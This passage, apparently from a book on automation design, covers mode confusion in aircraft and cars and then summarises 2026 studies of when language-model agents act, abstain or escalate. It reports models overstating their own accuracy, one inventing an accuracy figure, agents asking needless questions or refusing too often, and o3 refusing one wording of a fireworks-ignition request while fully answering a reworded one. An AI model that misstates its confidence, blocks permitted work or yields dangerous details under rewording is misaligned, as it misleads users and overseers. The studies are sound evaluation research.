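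One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, so ordinary flights would rarely have exposed these gaps.

Several of the tasks were questions about hypothetical events, so the counts mostly measure what pilots could predict rather than how many changes they missed. But the researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display where the indication had disappeared.

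Rosenkrans cites a Boeing finding that 30% to 40% of mode changes go undetected, even though the display draws a green box around each one. He also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers induced uncommanded changes to the vertical mode. Eleven of 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path, although the display showed every change normally.

If a pilot misses 35% of changes, independently of one another, about 98.7% of flights with ten changes would include at least one missed change. Most missed changes must therefore do no harm, so a designer needs to know which changes are dangerous to miss as well as how many changes people miss.

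None of these percentages applies directly to newer machines. Even for similar pilots, a sample of 20 is small, so the 80% who left out the throttle step could reflect a true rate from about 56% to 94%. The pilots were also volunteers and flew without a second pilot who might have caught their mistakes.

The studies show that trained professionals can fail to predict a machine that follows fixed rules and displays its mode. An operator supervising a classifier has no fixed rules to learn, which should make prediction harder. But a robotaxi may have fewer modes than an airliner, and it can often stop safely while somebody works out what is happening.

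### One pedal with two effects

Asaf Degani, who co-wrote the remote-control example, once set his car's cruise control to 40 mph on a rainy night. When traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, drove at 60 mph for about ten miles, and forgot that the cruise control was on. On a downhill exit ramp he released the pedal, expecting to slow down for the junction ahead. When the car slowed to just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over and accelerated. He lost control of the car as it sped into the junction, which was fortunately empty.

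Andre and Degani model the system as five levels, each combining a state of the machine with what the driver is doing.

| Level | State of the cruise control | How the car gets there | Effect of releasing the gas pedal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Driver switches it off | Car keeps slowing |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Driver switches it on | Car keeps slowing |
| 3 | On, speed stored but not engaged | Driver brakes at level 4 or 5 | Car keeps slowing |
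| 4 | Engaged, but driver is overriding it | Driver presses the gas pedal at level 5 | Car slows to the set speed, then moves to level 5 |
| 5 | Controlling the speed | Driver presses "set" or "resume", or car slows to the set speed at level 4 | Foot is already off the pedal |

Only the move from level 4 to level 5 happens automatically. In Degani's car, the controls looked the same at levels 2 and 4, and no light showed that the cruise control was engaged. Even a driver who had memorized the table couldn't tell from the controls what releasing the pedal would do.

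A designer can look for this flaw in any state machine. If g(s) is what the user can see in state s, the flaw exists wherever

g(s) = g(s′), but the same input has different effects in s and s′.

A light for "engaged" would distinguish level 2 from level 4, but not from level 3. At level 3, the "resume" button makes the car return to its stored speed, while at level 2 there is no speed to resume. Displaying the stored speed, and lighting it up only when the system is engaged, would distinguish all three levels.

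Software for remote operators could have a similar flaw. Suppose a robotaxi sends two kinds of request, one to confirm a label and one for permission to move, and the operator answers both with the same "yes" button. If the screen shows only a stopped car and the button, an operator who means to confirm "person ahead" could send the car towards that person.

### Air Inter Flight 148

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots could set the autopilot's descent as an angle or as a vertical speed. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), both modes used the same knob and the same display window. The window showed "3.3" for a slope of 3.3 degrees in angle mode and "33" for 3,300 feet per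 minute in vertical speed mode.

The captain had correctly worked out that the approach needed a 3.3-degree slope. At about 180 knots, that means descending at roughly 1,050 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300. The investigators concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. The table gives the main events, timed back from the impact.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
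|---|---|
| 58 | The descent began |
| 41 | The vertical speed indicator was at the end of its scale and had turned amber |
| 32 | The aircraft dropped below the correct slope |
| 28 | The captain noticed the high airspeed and began extending the airbrakes |
| 18 | The aircraft was about 550 feet below the minimum altitude for its position |
| 16 | The captain said they would have to watch the descent, and the co-pilot talked about their sideways alignment |
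| 1 | An automatic voice called out a height of 200 feet |

The investigators could not establish exactly how the setting was made. The crew may have forgotten to change modes, or pressed an identical button next to the knob by mistake. Or the captain may have meant to use vertical speed but entered "3.3" out of habit, which would be a mistake about the number rather than the mode. The investigators thought an equipment fault very unlikely.

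Whichever it was, the design made the mistake hard to notice. The digits in the window were three times as large as the letters identifying the mode. A second display also showed the mode, but a pilot had to look almost directly at it to read it. The main flight display showed the chosen heading, speed and altitude, but not the chosen rate or angle of descent.

The pilots were also busy lining up with the runway after turning too tightly, and both were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's summary, *Airbus A320-111*, adds that they communicated poorly. So mode confusion was a probable cause, but not the only one.

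If the crew did select the wrong mode, they at least had their own action to remember, whereas an operator has no such clue after an indirect change.

### Recent experiments with drivers

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) had people supervise a partly automated car in a driving simulator. In every automated trial, the car silently followed a path that would end in a side collision with one of two motorcycles unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system was still in development and might detect objects falsely.

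This design tests whether a driver notices that the machine is wrong about the world, and doesn't require the driver to be confused about the mode. Drivers who are warned beforehand and experience a failure in every automated trial would probably be more alert than on an ordinary commute. Their success here would therefore be weak evidence that drivers cope on real roads, but failure would be more worrying.

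Attention matters for mode awareness but doesn't guarantee it. Some pilots have looked at a display for minutes without noticing that an indication was missing. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) studied 34 people in a simulator across seven events. The participants came from a university in eastern France and the surrounding area, and there were more of them than the 26 calculated to give a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

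A more direct test would change the script without warning and ask the operator which one was running. Sarter and Woods caution that pausing a simulation to ask such questions can remind people what to look for. They prefer to include events that an aware operator would respond to and interview the operator afterwards. A test for remote staff could switch a car from waiting to pulling over and measure how long the staff take to respond correctly.

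### Fewer modes and clearer displays

The simplest remedy is to have fewer modes. A typical airliner had about 25 in 2004, according to Boeing research that Rosenkrans cites. Boeing later designed an experimental system with seven and labelled its displays with what the aircraft was doing, such as "climb" or "left turn". Rosenkrans doesn't report whether pilots confused these modes less often.

Merging modes can also hide a difference the operator needs to know about. A robotaxi stopped in traffic looks the same from outside as one stopped with a person underneath, but an operator can safely tell only the first to proceed. Designers should merge two modes on the display only if the operator should respond to both the same way.

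After the Strasbourg accident, the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* called for an unambiguous display of the descent setting. According to the FAA, an update added two zeros to displayed vertical speeds, so "-33" became "-3300". The commission also wanted the chosen value to appear on the main flight display, where pilots check their other settings.

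An agent that acts on a label should display the label, its confidence in that label and its next step. The car in the earlier collision example could display "Side impact, 95%. Person underneath, 5%. Pulling over in 10 seconds." An operator could then compare the label with the camera image before the car moved.

Showing only "Side impact, 95%" would falsely reassure the operator, because a 5% chance of a person underneath is 50 times the car's threshold for staying put. The display should therefore also show the most dangerous alternative. The percentages have to be well calibrated, or they will give the operator false confidence.

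Advance notice helps only if it leaves time to respond. A display of the Cruise car's pullover would have shown remote staff the correct mode, but too late, because they connected after the pullover had begun.

### Warnings graded by likelihood

The Air Inter aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. The airline had not installed one because French test flights in the 1970s had produced many false alarms and French rules didn't require it. In the United States, airliners flew into the ground under control an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975. After airlines began installing the system, the number fell to two a year or fewer.

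This experience suggests that a warning can be worth having even if it is usually wrong. But people may learn to ignore it, particularly if it sounds the same for a remote possibility as for a serious one. Grading warnings by likelihood is one way to reduce that problem.

The collision detector from an earlier section gives a "clear", "unclear" or "alarm" reading. If 1 impact in 200 traps someone, these are its results over 10,000 impacts.

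| Reading | Number of readings | People trapped | Chance that someone is trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 543 | 45 | 8.3% |
| Unclear | 1,497 | 4.5 | 0.3% |
| Clear | 7,960 | 0.5 | 0.006% |

If "unclear" and "alarm" triggered the same warning, operators would get 2,040 warnings, only one in 41 of them for a trapped person. With separate warnings, one in 12 alarms would be for a trapped person, compared with one in 333 "unclear" warnings. Staff could respond to an alarm immediately, and after an unclear reading they could check the camera when they had time. The car should stay where it is in both cases.

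A machine should also warn its operator before it gives up control. The FAA guidance that Rosenkrans describes covers an autopilot holding the controls over to one side, for example because of ice on a wing. If it disconnects without warning, the pilot suddenly has to manage an aircraft that is already out of balance. An earlier alert, an approach some specialists call "bark before bite", gives the pilot time to take over deliberately.

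### Comparing the user's model with the machine's

Designers can search for possible mode confusion before anyone uses the system. They write one state machine for how the system works and another for how a user believes it works. Software then tries every input in every combination of states the two can reach, and reports where the system does something the user wouldn't expect.

If the driver of Degani's car believed that pressing the gas pedal turns off cruise control until someone presses a button, the search would quickly find the problem.

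| Event | Driver's model | Actual system |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses "set" at 40 mph | Machine controls speed | Level 5, machine controls speed |
| Driver presses the gas pedal | Driver controls speed | Level 4, driver controls speed |
| Driver releases the pedal and the car slows to 40 mph | Driver controls speed | Level 5, machine controls speed |

Rosenkrans describes a related search by NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins, which used a simplified model of a regional jet's autoflight system. The researchers analysed only part of the model and found hidden modes, inputs the system ignored, unintended side effects and missing feedback about the current mode.

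The method depends on a realistic model of the user. In Sarter and Woods's study, six of the 20 pilots wrongly believed that pressing the approach button again would turn the approach mode off. A designer who assumed that every user had mastered the manual would miss the confusion this belief could cause. Interviews and simulator tests can supply more realistic user models, including several for the same machine.

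When the agent uses a classifier, the software can treat every label as possible at every moment. This covers wrong labels and sudden changes of label without a model of the neural network. The search can show that a wrong label would leave the operator unable to tell what the car was about to do, but it can't show how often the classifier will produce that label.

### Do more displays add too much work?

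Operators have limited time to look at extra information, especially in an emergency. Woods and Sarter (1998) argue in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that demands on people's attention rise as a situation becomes more unusual or urgent. Any extra work needed to use the machine then comes when they have the least attention to spare. The crew near Strasbourg already had several signs that something was wrong, so one more small indicator might not have saved them.

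This is a strong objection to adding displays but a weaker one to improving them. Writing "-3300" instead of "-33", for example, gives pilots nothing extra to monitor. Sarter and Woods also suggest using sound or touch to announce mode changes, because operators' eyes are often busy. They are more sceptical of requiring everyone's consent before each change, since automation is supposed to reduce people's work. Such requests can pile up, as Waymo's confirmation requests did during the San Francisco blackout.

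For remote staff, the number of messages matters as much as their design. Suppose one person supervises 40 cars, each car changes script every five minutes, and reading about a change takes three seconds. That person would get eight messages a minute and spend 24 seconds of every minute reading them. Showing only the most important 5% of messages would cut that to 1.2 seconds.

The software must not decide when to send those messages based on confidence alone, because a car that is confident in a wrong label would then never alert anyone. Some scripts, such as any movement after a collision, should always trigger a message because of the harm they could do.

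### Adding confusion to the cost of a branch

If an operator can intervene, changing scripts carries a risk that the operator will miss the change and do the wrong thing. The designer can add this risk to the cost matrix by using

C′(i, j) = C(i, j) + qH,

where q is the chance that the operator misses a change to script i, and H is the average extra harm when that happens. If the agent keeps running the same script, there is no change to miss and the extra term is zero.

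Suppose a shuttle is waiting behind an obstacle. Continuing to wait has an expected loss of 1, and creeping past has an expected loss of 0.6 before allowing for confusion. Operators miss 35% of script changes, and one missed change in 50 leads to a conflicting command with a loss of 100, so H, the expected loss per missed change, is 2. The total expected loss from creeping past is then 0.6 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.3, and the shuttle should keep waiting. If a better display reduced missed changes to 10%, the total would fall to 0.8 and the shuttle should creep past.

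Confusion can also undermine a safeguard the designer has counted on. Suppose pulling over with someone underneath carries a penalty of 1,000, but the designer assumes remote staff will stop the car in time in 80% of cases. The designer might then enter a penalty of 200, which raises the threshold for staying put from about 0.1% to 0.5%.

If staff really stop the car in only 10% of cases, because they connect late or don't realise it is pulling over, the cost should be 900. At a 0.3% chance that someone is underneath, the car would pull over at an expected cost of 2.7, although staying put would cost about 1. The designer should enter the full 1,000 until the company has measured how often its staff intervene in time, using the displays they will actually have.

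## Do language-model agents act and ask in line with the costs?

Many newer agents run on language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such an agent might read a loan application, predict whether the lender would approve it, and either act on that prediction or pass the case to a person. The agent usually has no written threshold for acting, so researchers have to infer one from what it does. Several have tested whether this threshold changes when the costs change.

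### The act-or-escalate experiments

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. In the four main tasks, drawn from records of human decisions, the models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved an application, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. A fifth task, included as a side check, used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. The six models that took it escalated at least 68% of these dilemmas.

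Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. It then made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

If escalating costs c, a wrong action costs W and a right one costs nothing, a model with probability p of being right should escalate when

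p < 1 − c/W.

This is Chow's rule with escalation in place of abstention. If a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, the threshold for acting is 75% confidence.

The formula assumes that the person is always right, which was true by definition here because the models were predicting people's decisions. If the person can be wrong, the threshold falls, as in the earlier rule for asking a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also accounts for the work the agent has left. If n steps remain and each costs k, the threshold rises by nk/W, because escalating now avoids those steps. Ten steps that each cost 1% as much as an error would raise it by ten percentage points.

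### How sure each model had to be

The accuracy in the hint varied from case to case, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could plot how often each model escalated at each accuracy. They fitted a straight line and found the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. That threshold is justified if a wrong action is a certain number of times as bad as escalating. The last column below gives that number, calculated with the formula.

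| Model | Implicit threshold | Ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The thresholds are approximate because some models' escalation rates went up and down instead of falling steadily as accuracy rose, but the spread in thresholds is far too wide for this to explain.

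The models had no information about costs in this test, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company can change its agent's threshold without meaning to when it switches models. If it replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions, an agent that had escalated most cases at 80% accuracy would start acting on most of them. Model size doesn't reliably predict the threshold, because the larger model had the higher threshold in the Qwen family and the lower one in the GPT-5 family.

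DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it had with a hint of 90%, they inferred that it acted as if it were 90% accurate. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their real accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% almost matched its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. The method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, but a model might also become more cautious because it has less information. The results are therefore better evidence of its behaviour than of its beliefs.

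Overconfidence has the same effect as lowering the threshold for acting. Suppose the threshold should be 75% and a model overestimates its accuracy by ten points. It will act on cases where its actual accuracy is as low as 65%. If escalating costs 1 and an error costs 4, acting at 65% accuracy has an expected cost of 1.4, compared with 1 for escalating.

### Cost framing, reasoning and fine-tuning

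The next test measured how often two of the models made the better choice when an error was four times as bad as escalating. "Cost framing" means the prompt stated this ratio. "Reasoning" means the model worked through more intermediate steps before choosing.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost framing | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
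| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first and third rows are hard to interpret, because a model that isn't given the ratio can't be expected to apply it. Comparing the second and fourth rows is fairer, because both models were given the ratio. There, reasoning raised the share of correct choices by 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less, so its choices were no better overall.

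DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, meaning that they trained it further on worked examples. Each example took the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost of acting in units of one escalation,

R × (1 − p),

and compared the result with 1. R is the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of escalating. With a hint of 80% and a ratio of 4, the cost is 0.8, so the model should act.

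The fine-tuned model chose correctly in every case on three of the four tasks, including the film task, which was not in its training examples. On hotel bookings, it scored 100% with two of the three wordings of the costs and 98.3% when the prompt gave the costs in dollars. It had therefore learned a general procedure rather than a set of answers.

However, that procedure needs an accuracy figure, which the hint always supplied in these tests. Without the hint, the score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

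The 84% average overstates how well the model chose, because five of the six cost ratios in the test were easier than the other one, a ratio of 4. For any accuracy between 75% and 85%, the formula recommends acting at a ratio of 2 and escalating at ratios of 8 or more, and those choices are right unless the real accuracy is unusually low or high. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the made-up accuracy figure mattered much more, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

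The fine-tuning taught the model to apply a threshold, but not to judge how likely it was to be right. A designer could estimate that probability from records of how the agent did on similar cases, though there may be no such records for a new kind of case.

### Stating the penalty for a wrong answer

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models become more cautious when the prompt raises the penalty for errors. Models were given exam questions worth 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models answered almost every question even at the highest penalties.

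Wang and colleagues then asked each model for its confidence and applied the formula themselves, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's scaled score rose from −0.688 to −0.004. But all ten models still scored below the 0 they would have got by never answering, because the formula, though correct, relied on stated confidence that was much too high.

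Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, offer an explanation for why models tend to answer rather than abstain. Most tests score only accuracy, so a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, and a model gets a higher score by guessing than by expressing uncertainty.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often models abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested small open models on factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 points. The models responded to the option of abstaining but not to the threshold, so a test at only one threshold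 could easily have made them appear to follow it.

Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, to a recalibrated estimate of the probability that the model's answer was right. This beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% when the calibration used the same questions as the test. When Moon calibrated the estimate on one set of questions and applied it to another, it did worse than that line at a threshold of 75%. If the threshold is in ordinary code, raising it won't make the agent act more often, but the probabilities still have to be calibrated for the cases the agent meets.

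Newer and larger models don't reliably do better. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, gave 20 models 15,000 questions with different costs for a wrong answer. Half of the questions called for a refusal, for instance because they rested on a false premise. A right answer or a proper refusal earned 1, a needless refusal lost 2 and a wrong answer lost an amount L that depended on the question. For an answerable question, a model should answer if its chance of being right is at least

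(L − 2)/(L + 1).

If L is 20, that is 86%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right, the most of any model, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got 62%. But Gemini had the best overall score, 0.823 out of 1, compared with 0.730 for Sol. Gemini declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, and Sol declined 62%. Reasoning before answering made models more accurate on answerable questions, but it also made them attempt more questions they should have declined, so the overall score rose for some models and fell for others.

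Lei and colleagues also told four models to assess the risk of each question before answering. This raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 0.14 and Qwen3.7 Plus's by less than 0.01. A plain hint about refusing raised all four scores by 0.07 to 0.13.

The benchmark doesn't purely test how well a model weighs costs, because a model can gain a lot just by recognising questions that have no proper answer. Other language models set the costs by comparing the questions and judging where a failure would do the most harm. Their ranking agreed fairly well with that of 25 human annotators (correlation 0.71).

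### Acting without resolving the uncertainty

An agent doesn't need to ask about something that wouldn't change its action. Suppose a group is choosing a flat and hasn't said whether it cares more about price or about the commute. If the same flat is best either way, the agent can choose it without asking. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into a rule. Let Aᵢ be the set of acceptable actions in the i-th case that is still possible. The agent should act if

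A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

contains at least one action. If every case has an acceptable action but no action is acceptable in all of them, the agent should ask the question that would settle the matter. If no flat meets the budget and commute limits at all, asking about preferences can't help, and the agent should propose the cheapest permitted change to the limits.

Like the max-min rule, this rule considers every remaining case and ignores how likely each is. That suits problems with a few clear possibilities, but one far-fetched case can mean that no action is shared by all the cases. The collision car could never rule out a trapped person, so under this rule it would never pull over without more information, however small the risk.

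Li and colleagues' rule also differs from one that waits until the agent is sure of the label. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, train several versions of a model and commit to an answer only if its lowest probability across the versions is higher than the highest probability of any other answer. Otherwise the system returns all the answers it can't rule out. A shuttle using that method might return both "adult" and "child", whereas under Li and colleagues' rule it would stop, because stopping is right for both.

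Li and colleagues tested four models on 4,320 problems about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing flats and matching people. The problems came in pairs that looked alike, but the model could solve only one of them at once, and the other needed a question or a changed limit. The table gives the errors of two of the models as percentages of the 2,160 problems of each kind.

| Model | Errors where it should have acted | Errors where it should have asked or changed a limit |
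|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 303 (14.0%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 468 (21.7%) | 83 (3.8%) |

Most of the errors were therefore needless interventions. This may not contradict the finding that models abstain too little on exam questions, because the tasks are different. Li and colleagues' prompts listed asking as a possible response, and Moon's results suggest that merely offering such an option can have a large effect.

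Needless questions may also be the better error. Astra's 18 other errors would together be worse than its 303 needless questions if each were more than about 17 times as bad as a needless question, as a wrong action easily could be. But needless questions lengthen any queue for human help.

Some of the errors come from the prompts. When Li and colleagues specified what each response had to contain, the accuracy of Astra's choices on a subset of the problems rose from 92.6% to 94.6%, and to 97.6% when it also had to give evidence. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.6% and then 94.2%. Having to write down the best action for each possible case probably makes it easier to notice that the same action is best in all of them.

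The original prompts also made the models' complete responses look worse than they were. With those prompts, 93% of Astra's responses had the right choice, but only 51% passed every check. Astra identified all 720 problems that needed a changed limit, but none of those responses passed because Astra left the resulting action out of the field that the checking program read. The prompts hadn't consistently stated that the action had to go there. With clearer instructions, 94% of Astra's responses passed.

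### Checking before committing

An agent can often find something out for itself instead of asking. A coding agent can test its assumptions about a file before it runs a program, but each test takes time. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) studied this trade-off in *Calibrate-Then-Act* with a game in which one of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess a box or look inside one first, and each look multiplies the prize by a number γ below 1.

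With two boxes, one look shows which box holds the prize, so looking is worth γ and guessing is worth p, the probability that the prize is in the likelier box. The agent should guess if p is greater than γ. For example, if each look shrinks the prize to 80% of its value, an agent that is 90% sure should guess and one that is 60% sure should look.

The main tests used three boxes and a small model, Qwen3-8B. When the model could reason but didn't have the probabilities, it followed the optimal strategy in 23% of games. With the probabilities in the prompt, it did so in 94%, and its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625. When the model couldn't reason, adding the probabilities raised that share only from 11% to 20%.

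The jump to 94% shows that a small model can carry out the comparison, but not that it reasoned badly before, since nobody could follow the optimal strategy without knowing the probabilities. The paper also states the two-box rule for any number of boxes, which makes the agent look too often. For example, with three equally likely boxes and γ at 0.4, guessing at once is worth 0.33, while looking first and then guessing is worth 0.27. The 94% may therefore measure agreement with a slightly imperfect strategy, though the higher average reward is still an improvement.

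In a more realistic test, the model could answer a factual question from memory or look up a document first. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was, corrected that figure using past results and put the corrected figure in the prompt. The correction cut the average calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029, but the reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. Better probabilities therefore improved decisions much less in this task than in the game.

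The last test used data files whose names gave clues about their format. The model could check the format first or just run its code and see whether it worked. Ding and colleagues trained one version by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This version in effect learned a fixed script, always checking first even when running the code carried only a small penalty. A version that also received estimated probabilities for each format during training adapted to the penalties, and its average reward was 3.5% higher. The gain is small, but it supports estimating the probabilities separately, because rewards alone didn't teach the model when checking was worthwhile.

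### From two scripts to graded answers

A chatbot that receives a possibly dangerous request also has to choose a scripted response. OpenAI used to train its models to comply fully if the user's intent seemed harmless and to refuse if it seemed harmful.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how a small change in wording could change which scripted action a model chose. OpenAI's o3 was given two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks, which would have been equally useful to a bomb-maker in either case. It fully answered the request worded like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the material at a distance.

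The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, replaced this training with a method they call safe-completion, which the company first used for GPT-5. It grades the answer instead of the user. During reinforcement learning, one program scores how helpful the response is, h, and another scores how well it follows the safety policy, s. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative. The scores in this table are invented to show how the reward works.

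| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance without working details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. General guidance is like the compromise scripts in earlier sections, which are tolerable whichever state is true. But the last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. A model can get more reward by breaking the policy slightly if that makes its answer helpful enough. How often this happens depends on how steeply the safety score falls for mild violations.

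Some labels remain. In an earlier stage of training, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, restricted guidance, and a refusal with alternatives. The policy also still requires the model to refuse anyone who openly states a harmful aim, even if the information itself would be allowed.

### Did safe-completion work?

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method used to train them. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too. The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, and a language model graded the responses.

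In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the intent is unclear, and left safety about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but other newer training may explain part of the difference.

In the controlled experiment, the helpfulness of safe responses to malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of this gain comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and a response with safety advice gets a higher one. People outside OpenAI also rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing the company's policy.

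| Human ratings | Refusal training | Safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Times rated the more helpful of a pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

These ratings are the best evidence that the method made answers more useful without making them more dangerous, because they don't depend on OpenAI's own grading model or rules. The first two columns matter most, because the training of those models differed only in the safety method.

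The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. Among unsafe responses to prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's had moderate or high potential harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. One would expect this when a model no longer has to choose between refusing and answering in full. A refusal-trained model that mistook harmful intent for harmless gave a full answer, whereas a model that has learned to leave out dangerous details may still leave out most of them after the same mistake.

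In the controlled experiment, however, safe-completion was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably of low severity.

### Is the new boundary harder to test?

The old policy drew what Yuan and colleagues call "clear boundaries" between benign and potentially harmful prompts. Such boundaries have some of the advantages of fixed scripts. An auditor can send the model a list of forbidden requests and count the refusals, and can recognise a refusal without knowing any chemistry.

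Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would make it materially easier to cause harm. Judging that takes expertise. If unsafe answers are rare, most of a grader's flags could be false, like most of the collision detector's alarms. Grading answers one at a time could also miss a user who collects an unsafe answer in harmless-looking pieces over many conversations.

But the old boundary was clear mainly in theory. In the fireworks example, an auditor who sent only the suspicious version would have recorded a correct refusal and never learned that a politer version got the full instructions. The refusal test is easy to run because it checks how the model reacts to certain wordings. Safety depends on whether the model reveals the dangerous details, and the new method is at least an attempt to measure that.

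For most dual-use requests, the gain seems worth the loss. The controlled comparison showed better safety on those prompts, and human raters found the answers more useful. The case for grading answers is weaker for openly malicious requests, because refusing them withholds little of legitimate value and is much easier to check. It therefore makes sense to keep a firm refusal rule for those requests and for the most dangerous information, and to grade the answers to everything else.

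*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the existing boundary between requests the model refuses and those it answers, but steers the refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives. An auditor could still test that boundary by counting refusals. But the method wouldn't correct the more dangerous mistake in the fireworks example, because the model would still fully answer a request it wrongly took to be harmless.
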